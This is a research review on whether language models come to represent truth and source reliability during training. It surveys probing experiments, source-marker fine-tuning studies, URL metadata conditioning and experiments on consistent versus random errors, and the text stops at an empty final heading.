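The argument's weak point is that training rewards a model for predicting what each source will say, and the model can do that without representing truth at all. Andreas (2022) demonstrated this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its writers believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each unsigned article lists ten propositions that its writer believes.

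Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on its activations midway through an article identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for A-type articles, 89 per cent of the articles it wrote were A-type. The network had learned to recognise and imitate its sources, but nothing in the data made A truer than B. Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, any belief about a given proposition.

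*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Collin Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features of this kind, so a researcher could go through them and find the one that represents the model's own knowledge. The paper argues that there would probably be many, and that they would be hard to distinguish from knowledge by logical consistency, since someone who believes in astrology also affirms a statement and denies its negation.

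A shared record of the truth can still take less storage than a separate record for each source. Suppose that 1,000 sources answer the same 10,000 yes/no questions, each with 95 per cent accuracy and independent errors. Storing every source's answers separately takes 10 million bits. Storing the true answers once, plus a list of each source's errors, takes about 2.9 million. A model without room for the errors can store only the 10,000 true answers and still predict 95 per cent of the claims. If the model has never seen a particular source answer a question, the shared record can also help it predict that answer, while a separate list for that source would have no entry.

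This advantage depends on errors being scattered. If the sources form two camps whose members all agree with each other, the model needs only two lists of answers and a record of each source's camp. Treating either list as the true one would not improve its predictions. Consistent with this, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found that its models partly filtered out random errors, but none filtered out a single coherent false rule.

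Which solution a model has learned matters to an overseer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes three possibilities for a model that can answer as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. The model might represent each character's knowledge only when that character is present. Nobody could then read the truth from its activations while it imitates the unreliable character. It might instead represent both characters' knowledge all the time. Or it might always represent the truth and adjust its output to suit the character, much like the list of true answers with exceptions.

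A shared record would also make the model learn more from reliable sources. Let t be the model's current probability that the answer to a question is "yes", and p the accuracy of the source. The source then says "yes" with probability

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)t.

The factor 2p − 1 is the source's edge over guessing. If t is one half and the source says "yes", a training step raises t in proportion to this edge, which is 0.9 for the site that is right 95 per cent of the time and zero for the one that is right half of the time. A source that is right only 5 per cent of the time has an edge of −0.9, so its "yes" lowers t just as strongly. Learning to predict text therefore teaches the model to favour reliable sources if it predicts claims using a shared t, though a neural network need not do so.

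### A one-layer network that learns to separate true from false

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a network small enough to show how such a representation could arise. They start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

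Each training example contains two statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Churchill's nationality is British", reduced to four symbols: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A network that has memorized the facts can check the first statement and use the result to predict the end of the second. If there are many possible attributes, this lowers its loss on the last symbol by

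H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving is a full bit when half of the examples are true, and 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

In the simplest version of the network, a single layer adds up contributions from the symbols it has read. The contributions from the first subject x and its attribute y come to

−α₁e(x) + α₂e(x′) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y).

Here g(x) is the correct attribute of x, and x′ is the subject for which y would have been correct. The e's and u's are perpendicular directions that represent symbols as inputs and as predictions, and the four coefficients are positive. After a true statement, x′ = x and g(x) = y, so the terms cancel in pairs. If all the coefficients equal 1, the sum is zero after a true statement and has length 2 after a false one.

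The network then rescales its activations to a standard length, a common step called layer normalization. A true statement has added less to the total, so everything else in the activations, including the prediction of the second attribute, ends up larger. The network therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. The same difference in size creates a truth direction, a weighted sum of the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, this network would have no such direction at the first attribute.

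They also trained a less restricted version on 512 subjects, with 99 per cent of the examples true. It learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches it memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first statement. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. It appeared quite suddenly, and at about the same time the network's predictions after false statements became less confident. A higher share of true examples delayed this second phase, but it still came at 99.9 per cent, where the saving is only 0.011 bits. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, went through the same phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on pairs of English sentences.

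The network tracks something close to the reliability of a source. Each example is like a short document by an author who either knows the facts or guesses, and the network estimates the author's reliability from the first claim. However, it does this separately for every example and keeps no record of any author. "True" here also means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data, so a misconception that appeared more often than the truth would count as true.

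It is less certain that false claims cluster in real text than the experiments might suggest. Ravfogel and colleagues point to a collection of news articles in which annotators marked about 2 per cent of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the collection and describe it in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge events solely from the text. An event marked as false is therefore one that, according to the article itself, did not happen, such as an attack that police prevented. An accurate article can contain several of these, so the figures are weak evidence that authors who get one thing wrong get others wrong too.

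### What carries over to large models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, and found that it was sensitive to context, as their hypothesis predicts. The model gave the correct ending of a factual statement 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and late layers. Shifting the activations towards "true" tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences. The drop in probability after false sentences has a simpler explanation, because a model that copies patterns from its prompt would also follow wrong answers with another wrong answer, without estimating anyone's reliability. The effect of shifting the activations is better evidence because it shows that information about truth affects what the model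 predicts.

Ravfogel and colleagues examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its training to see when this information appears. Each copy had to complete a factual statement that followed either true or false statements. They measured how often the model completed it correctly and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart. The probe's score is 0.5 at chance and 1 if perfect.

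| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The model again learns facts before the truth signal emerges, but the two phases overlap and there is no sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. They found no evidence that layer normalization creates the signal in Pythia, so the small network shows one way a truth direction can arise, but it may arise differently in large models.

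Later work also casts doubt on whether models have a single, general truth variable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models contain a general truth direction alongside others specific to one domain. Shifting the activations along a domain-specific direction made models more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction slightly worsened performance. Models may therefore contain a general truth signal that their answers don't depend on.

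Models also don't necessarily come to favor truth over plausibility as training goes on. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied copies of the OLMo3 models saved at different points in training. They gave the models examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. At some points in training the models' answers matched what was true, and at others what merely sounded true, with sudden switches in both directions. Wen and colleagues attribute the switches to competition for limited capacity between general mechanisms and shallow ones learned earlier. If they are right, a small reduction in loss may be enough to produce a representation of truth in a network with nothing else to learn, but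 not enough to make a model that has to predict all kinds of text use it consistently.

### Outperforming the sources by averaging them

A model can also become more accurate than its sources without working out which of them are reliable. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) considers a model trained on answers from many experts to the same kinds of question. If the model imitates them perfectly, it gives each answer as often as they do, so its average score is the average of theirs and cannot beat the best expert's.

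This changes when the model stops giving each answer as often as the experts do. Developers can bring this about by lowering the model's temperature, a number that controls how random its output is. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always gives the answer it rates most probable, which amounts to choosing the experts' most common answer. Suppose that 40 per cent of experts give the right answer to each question, and 10 per cent give each of six wrong ones. A model that imitates them is right 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and always right at a temperature of zero.

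Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models on the moves and results of online games by players below a certain rating, without including the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 both played at a level of around 1,500. The model trained on games by players rated below 1,500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' mistakes vary less and so cancel out less, and they did find less variety in stronger players' moves.

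In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied factual knowledge instead of chess. They created a fictional world and 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20 per cent of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. After they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the experts' writing, it answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

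Shared errors remove this advantage. If 40 per cent of experts give the right answer but 45 per cent share the same misconception, a model at a temperature of zero is always wrong, whereas imitating an expert at random would make it right 40 per cent of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that the right answer can still be the most common one in the text if people write more about what they know. If 10 specialists know the answer and 90 other people share a misconception, each specialist has to write more than nine times as much on the topic as each of the others. In their experiment, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and each wrote mostly about their own field, even if each knew only 1 per cent of the facts. However, the simulated experts' mistakes were random substitutions, so the experiment does not show how much specialisation it takes to overcome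 a popular misconception.

None of this requires the model to know who is reliable. In the chess games, every player's move counts equally, and in the fictional world, specialists have more influence because they write more. Zhang and colleagues mention that a model might also surpass its experts by weighting them, if some experts were more likely than others to answer a given question, but they leave this to future work. A model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything about its sources.

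### How fine-tuning could put reliability to use

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text of both encyclopedias and rumour forums, so it does not favour true answers over false ones when a user asks a question. In Owain Evans's account, fine-tuning adds this preference. People rate the model's answers for truthfulness, and training on these ratings strengthens whatever produced the good answers. Since the model learned much of its information from human texts, this training gives more influence to texts that resemble the sources of the highly rated answers.

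Evans offers a simplified picture, which he credits to Andrew Trask. In it, the model has memorized its training documents and answers by taking a vote among them. Each document's weight depends on how similar it is to the question, and fine-tuning adds weight to the kinds of document that led to truthful answers. When GPT-3.5 says, without working through any steps, that Fermat's Last Theorem is not false, Evans is confident that it has not evaluated the proof. It relies on text from mathematicians and encyclopedias.

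Evans considers the account inaccurate as it stands because models can also answer arithmetic questions that appear in no document. He also expects models answering without written reasoning to do poorly on topics where nearly all the human sources are poor. Under this account, mistakes by the people who rate the answers also affect which documents the model relies on. If raters mistake a formal tone for accuracy, fine-tuning will give more weight to formal documents, whether or not they are accurate. Evans presents no new experiments, so the account is best treated as a hypothesis about how a model gets from representing reliability to acting on it.

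### What experiments can test

Researchers can test much of this theory by adding source markers, such as random strings, to training documents and controlling how accurate the documents with each marker are. They then add marked documents with new claims about subjects that appear nowhere else, and ask the model about those subjects without any marker. If the model relies on a shared record of the truth, it should internalize more of the claims that carried the accurate marker. If it stores separate beliefs for each source, there is no reason to expect this difference. The difference should disappear when researchers shuffle the markers so that they no longer indicate accuracy. If a marker always accompanies false answers to yes/no questions, the model should even learn the opposite of each new claim that carries it.

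The theory also predicts that the preference will appear only after the model has memorized some of the facts, because the model cannot learn which marker is accurate before then. If false documents are rare, the preference should appear even later.

A researcher can test whether a model has learned which sources are reliable, or only the majority view, by having a reliable document disagree with several less reliable ones. Suppose one document carries a marker of sources that are right 95 per cent of the time, and it answers "yes" to a new question. Six independent documents carry markers of sources that are right 60 per cent of the time, and they answer "no". A model that has only absorbed the majority view will answer "no", while one that weights its sources correctly will favour "yes" at odds of about 1.7 to 1.

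## Training experiments with marked sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each of 4,000 famous people an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some training documents were definitions linking an alias to a person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is another random string that marks the source. Other documents contained a question about an alias and the answer, such as "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". No document contained both a definition and a question, so the model could use a definition to answer a question only if it had stored the definition in its weights.

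Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. In stage one, definitions with the first marker always matched the answers. If one linked the alias xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the second marker never matched the answers, so one might link an alias to Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in Britain. There were six questions about each person, on topics such as birth, occupation and nationality. The researchers trained the model on five of them and kept the sixth as a test.

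In stage two, the researchers trained the model only on definitions, using new aliases and new people. All the definitions were correct, and each carried the reliable marker, the unreliable marker, or a third marker that the model had never seen. Because stage two contained no questions, the marker was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable, and the model could not lower its training loss by treating the markers differently. The researchers then tested the model with questions about the new aliases, without showing any marker.

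The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable marker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it appeared across 20 runs, each with new aliases and markers. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them afterwards. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because stage one changed how the model learned in stage two, although the training wasn't designed to do that.

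A more direct question, "What is the name of xyz?", produced lower accuracy overall but a much wider gap between the two markers. On this test, the model did best on definitions with the third marker, which it had never seen before stage two. If the model had simply learned to trust one source and distrust another, its accuracy with the new marker should have fallen between the other two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why this happened. When they trained a model on the documents from both stages together, it did do better with the reliable marker than with the new one. The experiment therefore shows that a marker with a good record leads to more internalization than one with a bad record, but it is less clear that a good record leads to more than no record.

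The model also never learned to disregard the unreliable source completely. In stage one, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition, so it had learned some of the false information.

### What changes the size of the effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often each marker's definitions matched the answers. When both markers were right half of the time, the model treated them alike, as the theory predicts for markers that carry no information. The difference in treatment grew as the markers became more informative. When the reliable marker was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model internalized the reliable marker's false definitions more than the unreliable marker's true ones, even though the questions and answers in the same training set contradicted the false definitions and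 supported the true ones. A model can apparently learn the occasional mistakes of a source with a good record despite direct evidence against them.

The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it was first noticeable at one billion parameters, perhaps because the smaller ones knew too little about the famous people to tell which definitions fitted. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. In T5-3B, which has a different architecture, the effect was weak on the first set of questions and absent on the second.

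The effect was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". When the name came before the alias, the model could barely use the definitions. This fits a known weakness of language models called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". How well a model uses a reliable source can therefore depend on how the source phrases its claims.

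Batch size, the number of documents the model processes before each change to its weights, also affected the preference for the reliable marker. Larger batches weakened the preference, and it almost vanished when one batch held nearly the whole training set. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so larger batches may simply have made the model learn less.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found some version of the effect in very different settings: a tiny language model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and an image classifier where a pattern of pixels served as the marker. In another variant, they put each definition in the prompt, next to the question. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable marker and ignore the others, even for new aliases. In this experiment, the model applied a source's record more fully to definitions in the prompt than to definitions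 it had seen only in training.

### Two explanations and a failed probe

One proposed explanation concerns gradients. For any document, the gradient is the list of numbers that describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Training moves the weights a small step of size η against the gradient. If g(D) is the gradient for a definition and g(Q) the gradient for a question about the same alias, a step on the definition changes the loss on the question by roughly

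−η g(D) · g(Q).

Training on a definition improves the model's answer more when the gradients for the definition and the answer point in more similar directions. Earlier research had found that training on small random batches tends to lead to weights where the gradients of different examples are aligned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that stage one produces strong alignment for definitions with the reliable marker and weaker alignment for the rest.

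They checked this before stage two began, using the definitions and questions that the model had not yet seen, and found that the gradients were better aligned for the reliable marker. This is only a partial explanation because, under the formula, alignment between a definition and its question is almost the same thing as the tendency to internalize the definition. Measuring the alignment therefore confirms that stage one created the tendency but does not explain how. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what produces the alignment.

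Their other hypothesis, selective retrieval, is that the model may store definitions in slightly different places depending on their marker, then learn in stage one to retrieve mainly from the place that helps it answer the questions. In stage two, new definitions would go to the same two places, and the model would continue to retrieve mainly from the useful one.

If the model chose between the two places by recalling an alias's marker, a probe should be able to find the marker in its activations while it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe to do this after stage one, but it did no better than guessing and could not tell whether an alias had ever had a definition. The probe succeeded when they moved the alias to the front of the definition, before the marker, although the model preferred the reliable marker under both word orders.

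In the standard version, the model learned more from reliable sources, but a linear probe could not detect which source an answer came from. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a source's reliability from the model as it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore revised their hypothesis. They suggested that the model may retrieve definitions only from where the reliable ones are stored, and so retrieve noise when an alias has no reliable definition.

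A more recent experiment supports the general idea behind selective retrieval. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, also trained models in two stages, but without any sources. One model first saw the capitals of invented countries only as plain statements. Another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and instructions such as "Name the capital of A". Both then received identical training on new capitals, all as plain statements. When prompted with a list entry in a format neither had seen, "- Capital of X:", the first model never gave the right capital and the second gave it 97.7 per cent of the time. Early training can therefore affect which later facts a model is able to use, even when it has learned those facts equally well. Most of the benefit remained when the earlier training gave every country another country's capital,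 with the model still succeeding 64 per cent of the time.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a third interpretation of their results, in which the two markers come to mean roughly "this is true" and "this is false". They tried the plain words "is" and "isn't" as markers, without stage one. The model internalized "is" statements better than "isn't" statements when asked for a person's name, but not when asked about the person's attributes. Understanding a marker as a label for falsehood evidently does not guarantee that a model will learn accordingly. The next section returns to this problem with text that is explicitly marked as false.

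### Two outlets that disagree

The definitions in stage two of that experiment never contradicted each other. In *Taken out of context*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues studied sources that openly disagree. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had one description from "TechNews" and a different one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also contained unsourced descriptions, each matching one of the two outlets' versions. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the share of these unsourced descriptions that matched its own. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

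| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three times out of four, the model followed it on 92 per cent of the chatbots, compared with the 75 per cent expected of a model that copied the proportions in its training data. The 60 per cent in the last row may be due to chance or to a slight preference for the name, since a pretrained model already has associations with "TechNews" that it lacks for a random string.

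The task only required the model to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried to get the model to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, for instance by answering in German, but the early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as a kind of inference to the best explanation, in which the model concludes from the evidence in its training data that a source is reliable. A more modest interpretation is that the model learns which marked documents help to predict the unmarked ones. That could be enough to succeed in both experiments, because the test question looks like the unmarked training text and one marker went with claims that agreed with that text.

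"Reliable" in these experiments means consistent with the rest of the data, even if the unmarked text is wrong. A rumour forum would qualify if enough other documents repeated its rumours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this danger, giving conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as examples. Neither experiment set one reliable document against several less reliable ones, so neither shows whether a model weighs sources by reliability or follows the majority.

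### Markers for useful documents

A third early result is often cited as evidence that models learn to identify good sources on their own. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information each model stored per weight. One eighth of the training text described a limited group of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths, the "junk", described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared no more than once.

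With the junk mixed in, the models stored up to 20 times less about the useful group than without it, although each useful fact appeared just as often in training. Training for three times as long still left a threefold loss. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful document, the loss shrank to a factor of two, and it disappeared with the longer training. They compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that a model can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn from them first, with no prior information about them.

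All the biographies were fictional, so the useful ones were no more accurate than the junk. They were useful because their facts were repeated many times in training. A marker that identifies them helps the model learn which facts are worth memorizing, which is valuable but different from learning which sources are reliable. If sources were judged by repetition, the best source on the bridge in the introduction would be the rumour forum, which gives the same date in forty posts. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that highly repetitive junk did no harm, which makes sense if the harm comes from trying to memorize facts that never recur.

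### Web addresses in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion was easy to try on real text, because collections of web pages normally record where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They trained the model to predict only the text after the domain name. They removed the domain names for the last tenth of pretraining so that the model would also work without them.

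A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens (words and word fragments), averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same text. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match that score, so including the addresses cut the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues saw gains at every size they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion weights, but they had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

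*Steerable by Design* explains why a source label should help. *Steerable by Design* (2026) imagines a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to guess the source f from the text so far, and its prediction for the next token x is an average over the possibilities:

p(x | text) = Σ p(x | text, f) p(f | text), summed over f.

A source label lets the model use its predictions for that source from the first word. In the earlier example of two websites, this would lower the loss by 0.21 bits per claim for a model that has learned the true answers. But a web address also helps the model predict vocabulary, tone and subject, and the formula applies equally to these. A label showing that a page comes from Reddit could therefore improve a model's predictions even if the model hasn't learned how often Reddit is right.

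The addresses affect the model's answers. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, in front of questions about everyday knowledge, their model answered 60.9 per cent correctly. It answered 54.7 per cent correctly with no address and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model seems to associate the trivia site with better answers than 4chan. Some of the benefit may come from format, though, since a trivia site is full of short questions with correct answers. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also raised scores. That site has no track record to learn, so the model must have relied on what the name suggests.

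### Reliability or grouping

Gao and colleagues propose two explanations for the saving in data and do not choose between them. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or the addresses may just help it organise a large and varied collection of text without learning which parts are good.

They compared several kinds of label in search of an answer:

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
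|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7% |
| A short topic, such as "technology leader biography" | 56.6% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |

The random strings worked as well as the real names, so the model does not need to recognise "wikipedia". This fits both explanations, because a model can also learn how reliable the text marked with a random string is, as it did in Krasheninnikov's experiment. But topic labels, which describe the content without identifying the source, produced nearly the same gain, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from grouping.

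Experiments with artificial languages support the same conclusion. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from a family of grammars and labelled each string with some of the rules used to produce it. Although the strings could not be true or false, the labels still improved the models' performance when the prompt was long enough to reveal which grammar was in use. With short prompts, the labels could make performance worse.

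Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar dependence on the prompt in real text. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on educational web pages and gave some of them each page's full URL. On tests where the prompt included five solved examples, a model trained on 60 billion tokens with URLs matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without the examples, the final scores were almost the same, 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. If the URLs had made the model learn more from good pages, that knowledge should also have helped without the examples. A model that is better at recognising what kind of text it is in would show this pattern, because five examples give it more to recognise.

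The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used the same recipe as Gao and colleagues, including web addresses for the first nine tenths of training and removing them for the rest, and found no gain over ordinary training. They used different data and tests, which may explain why their results differ.

In the same study, labelling pages by quality brought no improvement, which would be surprising if the model were using labels to identify good sources. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the coarseness of the labels. When a score about ten times finer replaced the original three-level one, the model again matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training with 60 billion. Finer topic labels helped too, though less. The quality score measures how educational a page is, according to a classifier trained on another language model's ratings, so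 a clear, well-organised page could score highly even if its dates were wrong.

The experiments also tested the parts of the web address separately. The domain name, which identifies the site, produced about half of the gain from the full address. The rest of the address, which often contains the page's title, produced a smaller gain. Some of the gain that looks like knowledge about the source therefore comes from hints about the page's subject.

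One result from Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suggests that models sort documents by quality without help. They put the same five meaningless tokens in front of every document, which gave the model space to record information but supplied none. The model's score rose from 46.7 to 47.1 per cent. After training, documents of high, medium and low quality interacted with the five tokens in visibly different ways, but documents on different topics did not. The researchers write that they still do not clearly understand why such labels work.

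*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes pretraining in which each document began with its type, language, domain and source. The stated reason was to make learning faster and more efficient.

Among recent pretraining experiments, the closest to a test of sources is about geography. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then named a country in the prompt and asked questions whose answers depend on it, such as when the school year starts. They measured how often a model shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries. Training with the labels raised this rate from 6.0 to 7.8 per cent for models with one billion weights, and from 21.4 to 24.1 per cent for models with three billion. So models can use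 what they learn about articles' origins to choose between two competing answers, although the larger size helped far more than the labels did. However, both answers are correct in their own countries, and the model never had to treat one source as less accurate than another.

Researchers could test whether a model learns which sources are reliable by repeating stage two of Krasheninnikov's experiment on a model pretrained with web addresses, using real sites' addresses as the markers. The sites would need to share a subject and style but differ in accuracy. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment or repeated the original on a model as large as current ones.

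## Training experiments with errors and with text marked as false

The markers in the previous section gave models a clue to which documents were accurate. Most false statements on the internet come with no such clue, or with one in ordinary words, such as a note that an article is satire. Researchers have therefore also trained models on contradictions without markers, and on false documents with explicit warnings.

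### Random errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. In one version of the training data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, they contained coherent errors, which follow a consistent false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

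Krestnikov then measured how each model divided its probability between right and wrong:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced for the problem. A model that only copies the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50 per cent.

| Weights in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent rule | Pairwise score, random errors |
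|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors, although both were equally common. The preference is modest, but a second set of problems from a different generator gave almost the same figure, 59.4 per cent. No model favoured the correct solution over a consistent false rule. The scores just below 50 per cent in that column do not show a preference for the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and the models give shorter texts more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3 per cent.

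The smaller models' low scores on random errors should also be interpreted with care, because a very small model gives some probability to wrong solutions it has never seen. When Krestnikov trained models on similar arithmetic with no errors, the smallest gave the correct answers a probability of only 64 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the largest.

Repetition affected random and consistent errors differently. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct one 20 per cent, but the largest model gave it 36 per cent. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons, and this rose to 90 per cent when 80 per cent of the solutions followed the rule. Krestnikov found that models did not favour the truth over consistent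 errors in ordinary text either. After training on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", models preferred the true version in only 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons.

If the same holds for dates, a forum whose members misremember a bridge's opening year in different ways would do little harm, but one that always swaps the last two digits, turning 1931 into 1913, could do a lot. The models in this experiment had no sources to assess. They favoured correct solutions only where the errors were hard to predict, so they fail when errors are shared, as truth discovery does.

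### A misleading score and a withdrawn explanation

The last column of the table shows the usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, and a model has learned that half of the solutions are wrong but not which error goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent. The correct solution then wins every comparison because it is 12 times as likely as any single wrong one, although the model has no preference between right and wrong. At 86 million weights, the pairwise score is 37 points above chance, while the full share is only 9 points above. In smaller models, the pairwise score shows a strong preference for correct solutions, but the full share shows none.

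This flaw undid the argument of an earlier version of Krestnikov's paper, which explained the preference by compression. One set of correct rules generates all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be stored one by one, so a model with limited room should favour the correct system. If so, a false system should do worse as it takes longer to describe. Krestnikov had tested this by mixing several false rules. Adding a second rule to the first raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 per cent, but the full share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. A further test used one false rule that relied on a table of between 1 and 64 numbers. Longer tables again raised the pairwise score but not the full share.

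Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that longer false systems do worse, and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work. The earlier calculation that a shared record of the truth saves storage is still correct, but these experiments do not show that it explains what the models learned. The rule with a one-number table was an exception to the main finding. It was perfectly consistent, yet the correct share was 55.6 per cent. This rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov cannot explain why its result differed.

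A better-controlled experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each false answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts. A digit in the problem determined which amount, so a model could learn to predict the error. Krestnikov made this harder by using the sum of two or three digits instead, and compared the results with errors that followed no pattern the models could learn. The figures are for models with 474 million weights, and all rows except the last use the same list of possible wrong answers.

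| What determines the false answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A sum of all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned to use | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |
| A single consistent rule | 49.9% |

The correct answer lost its advantage when the model could work out which error to expect. Models with up to 3.1 billion weights showed the same difference between the chance and one-digit conditions. Even where the figure was 43.4 per cent, the correct answer received almost twice as much probability as the particular false answer in the data. The remaining probability went to other wrong answers, so the low figure may partly reflect weaker arithmetic. The models also trained on different problems in each condition, so the results could have other causes.

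### Repeating a falsehood to a trained model

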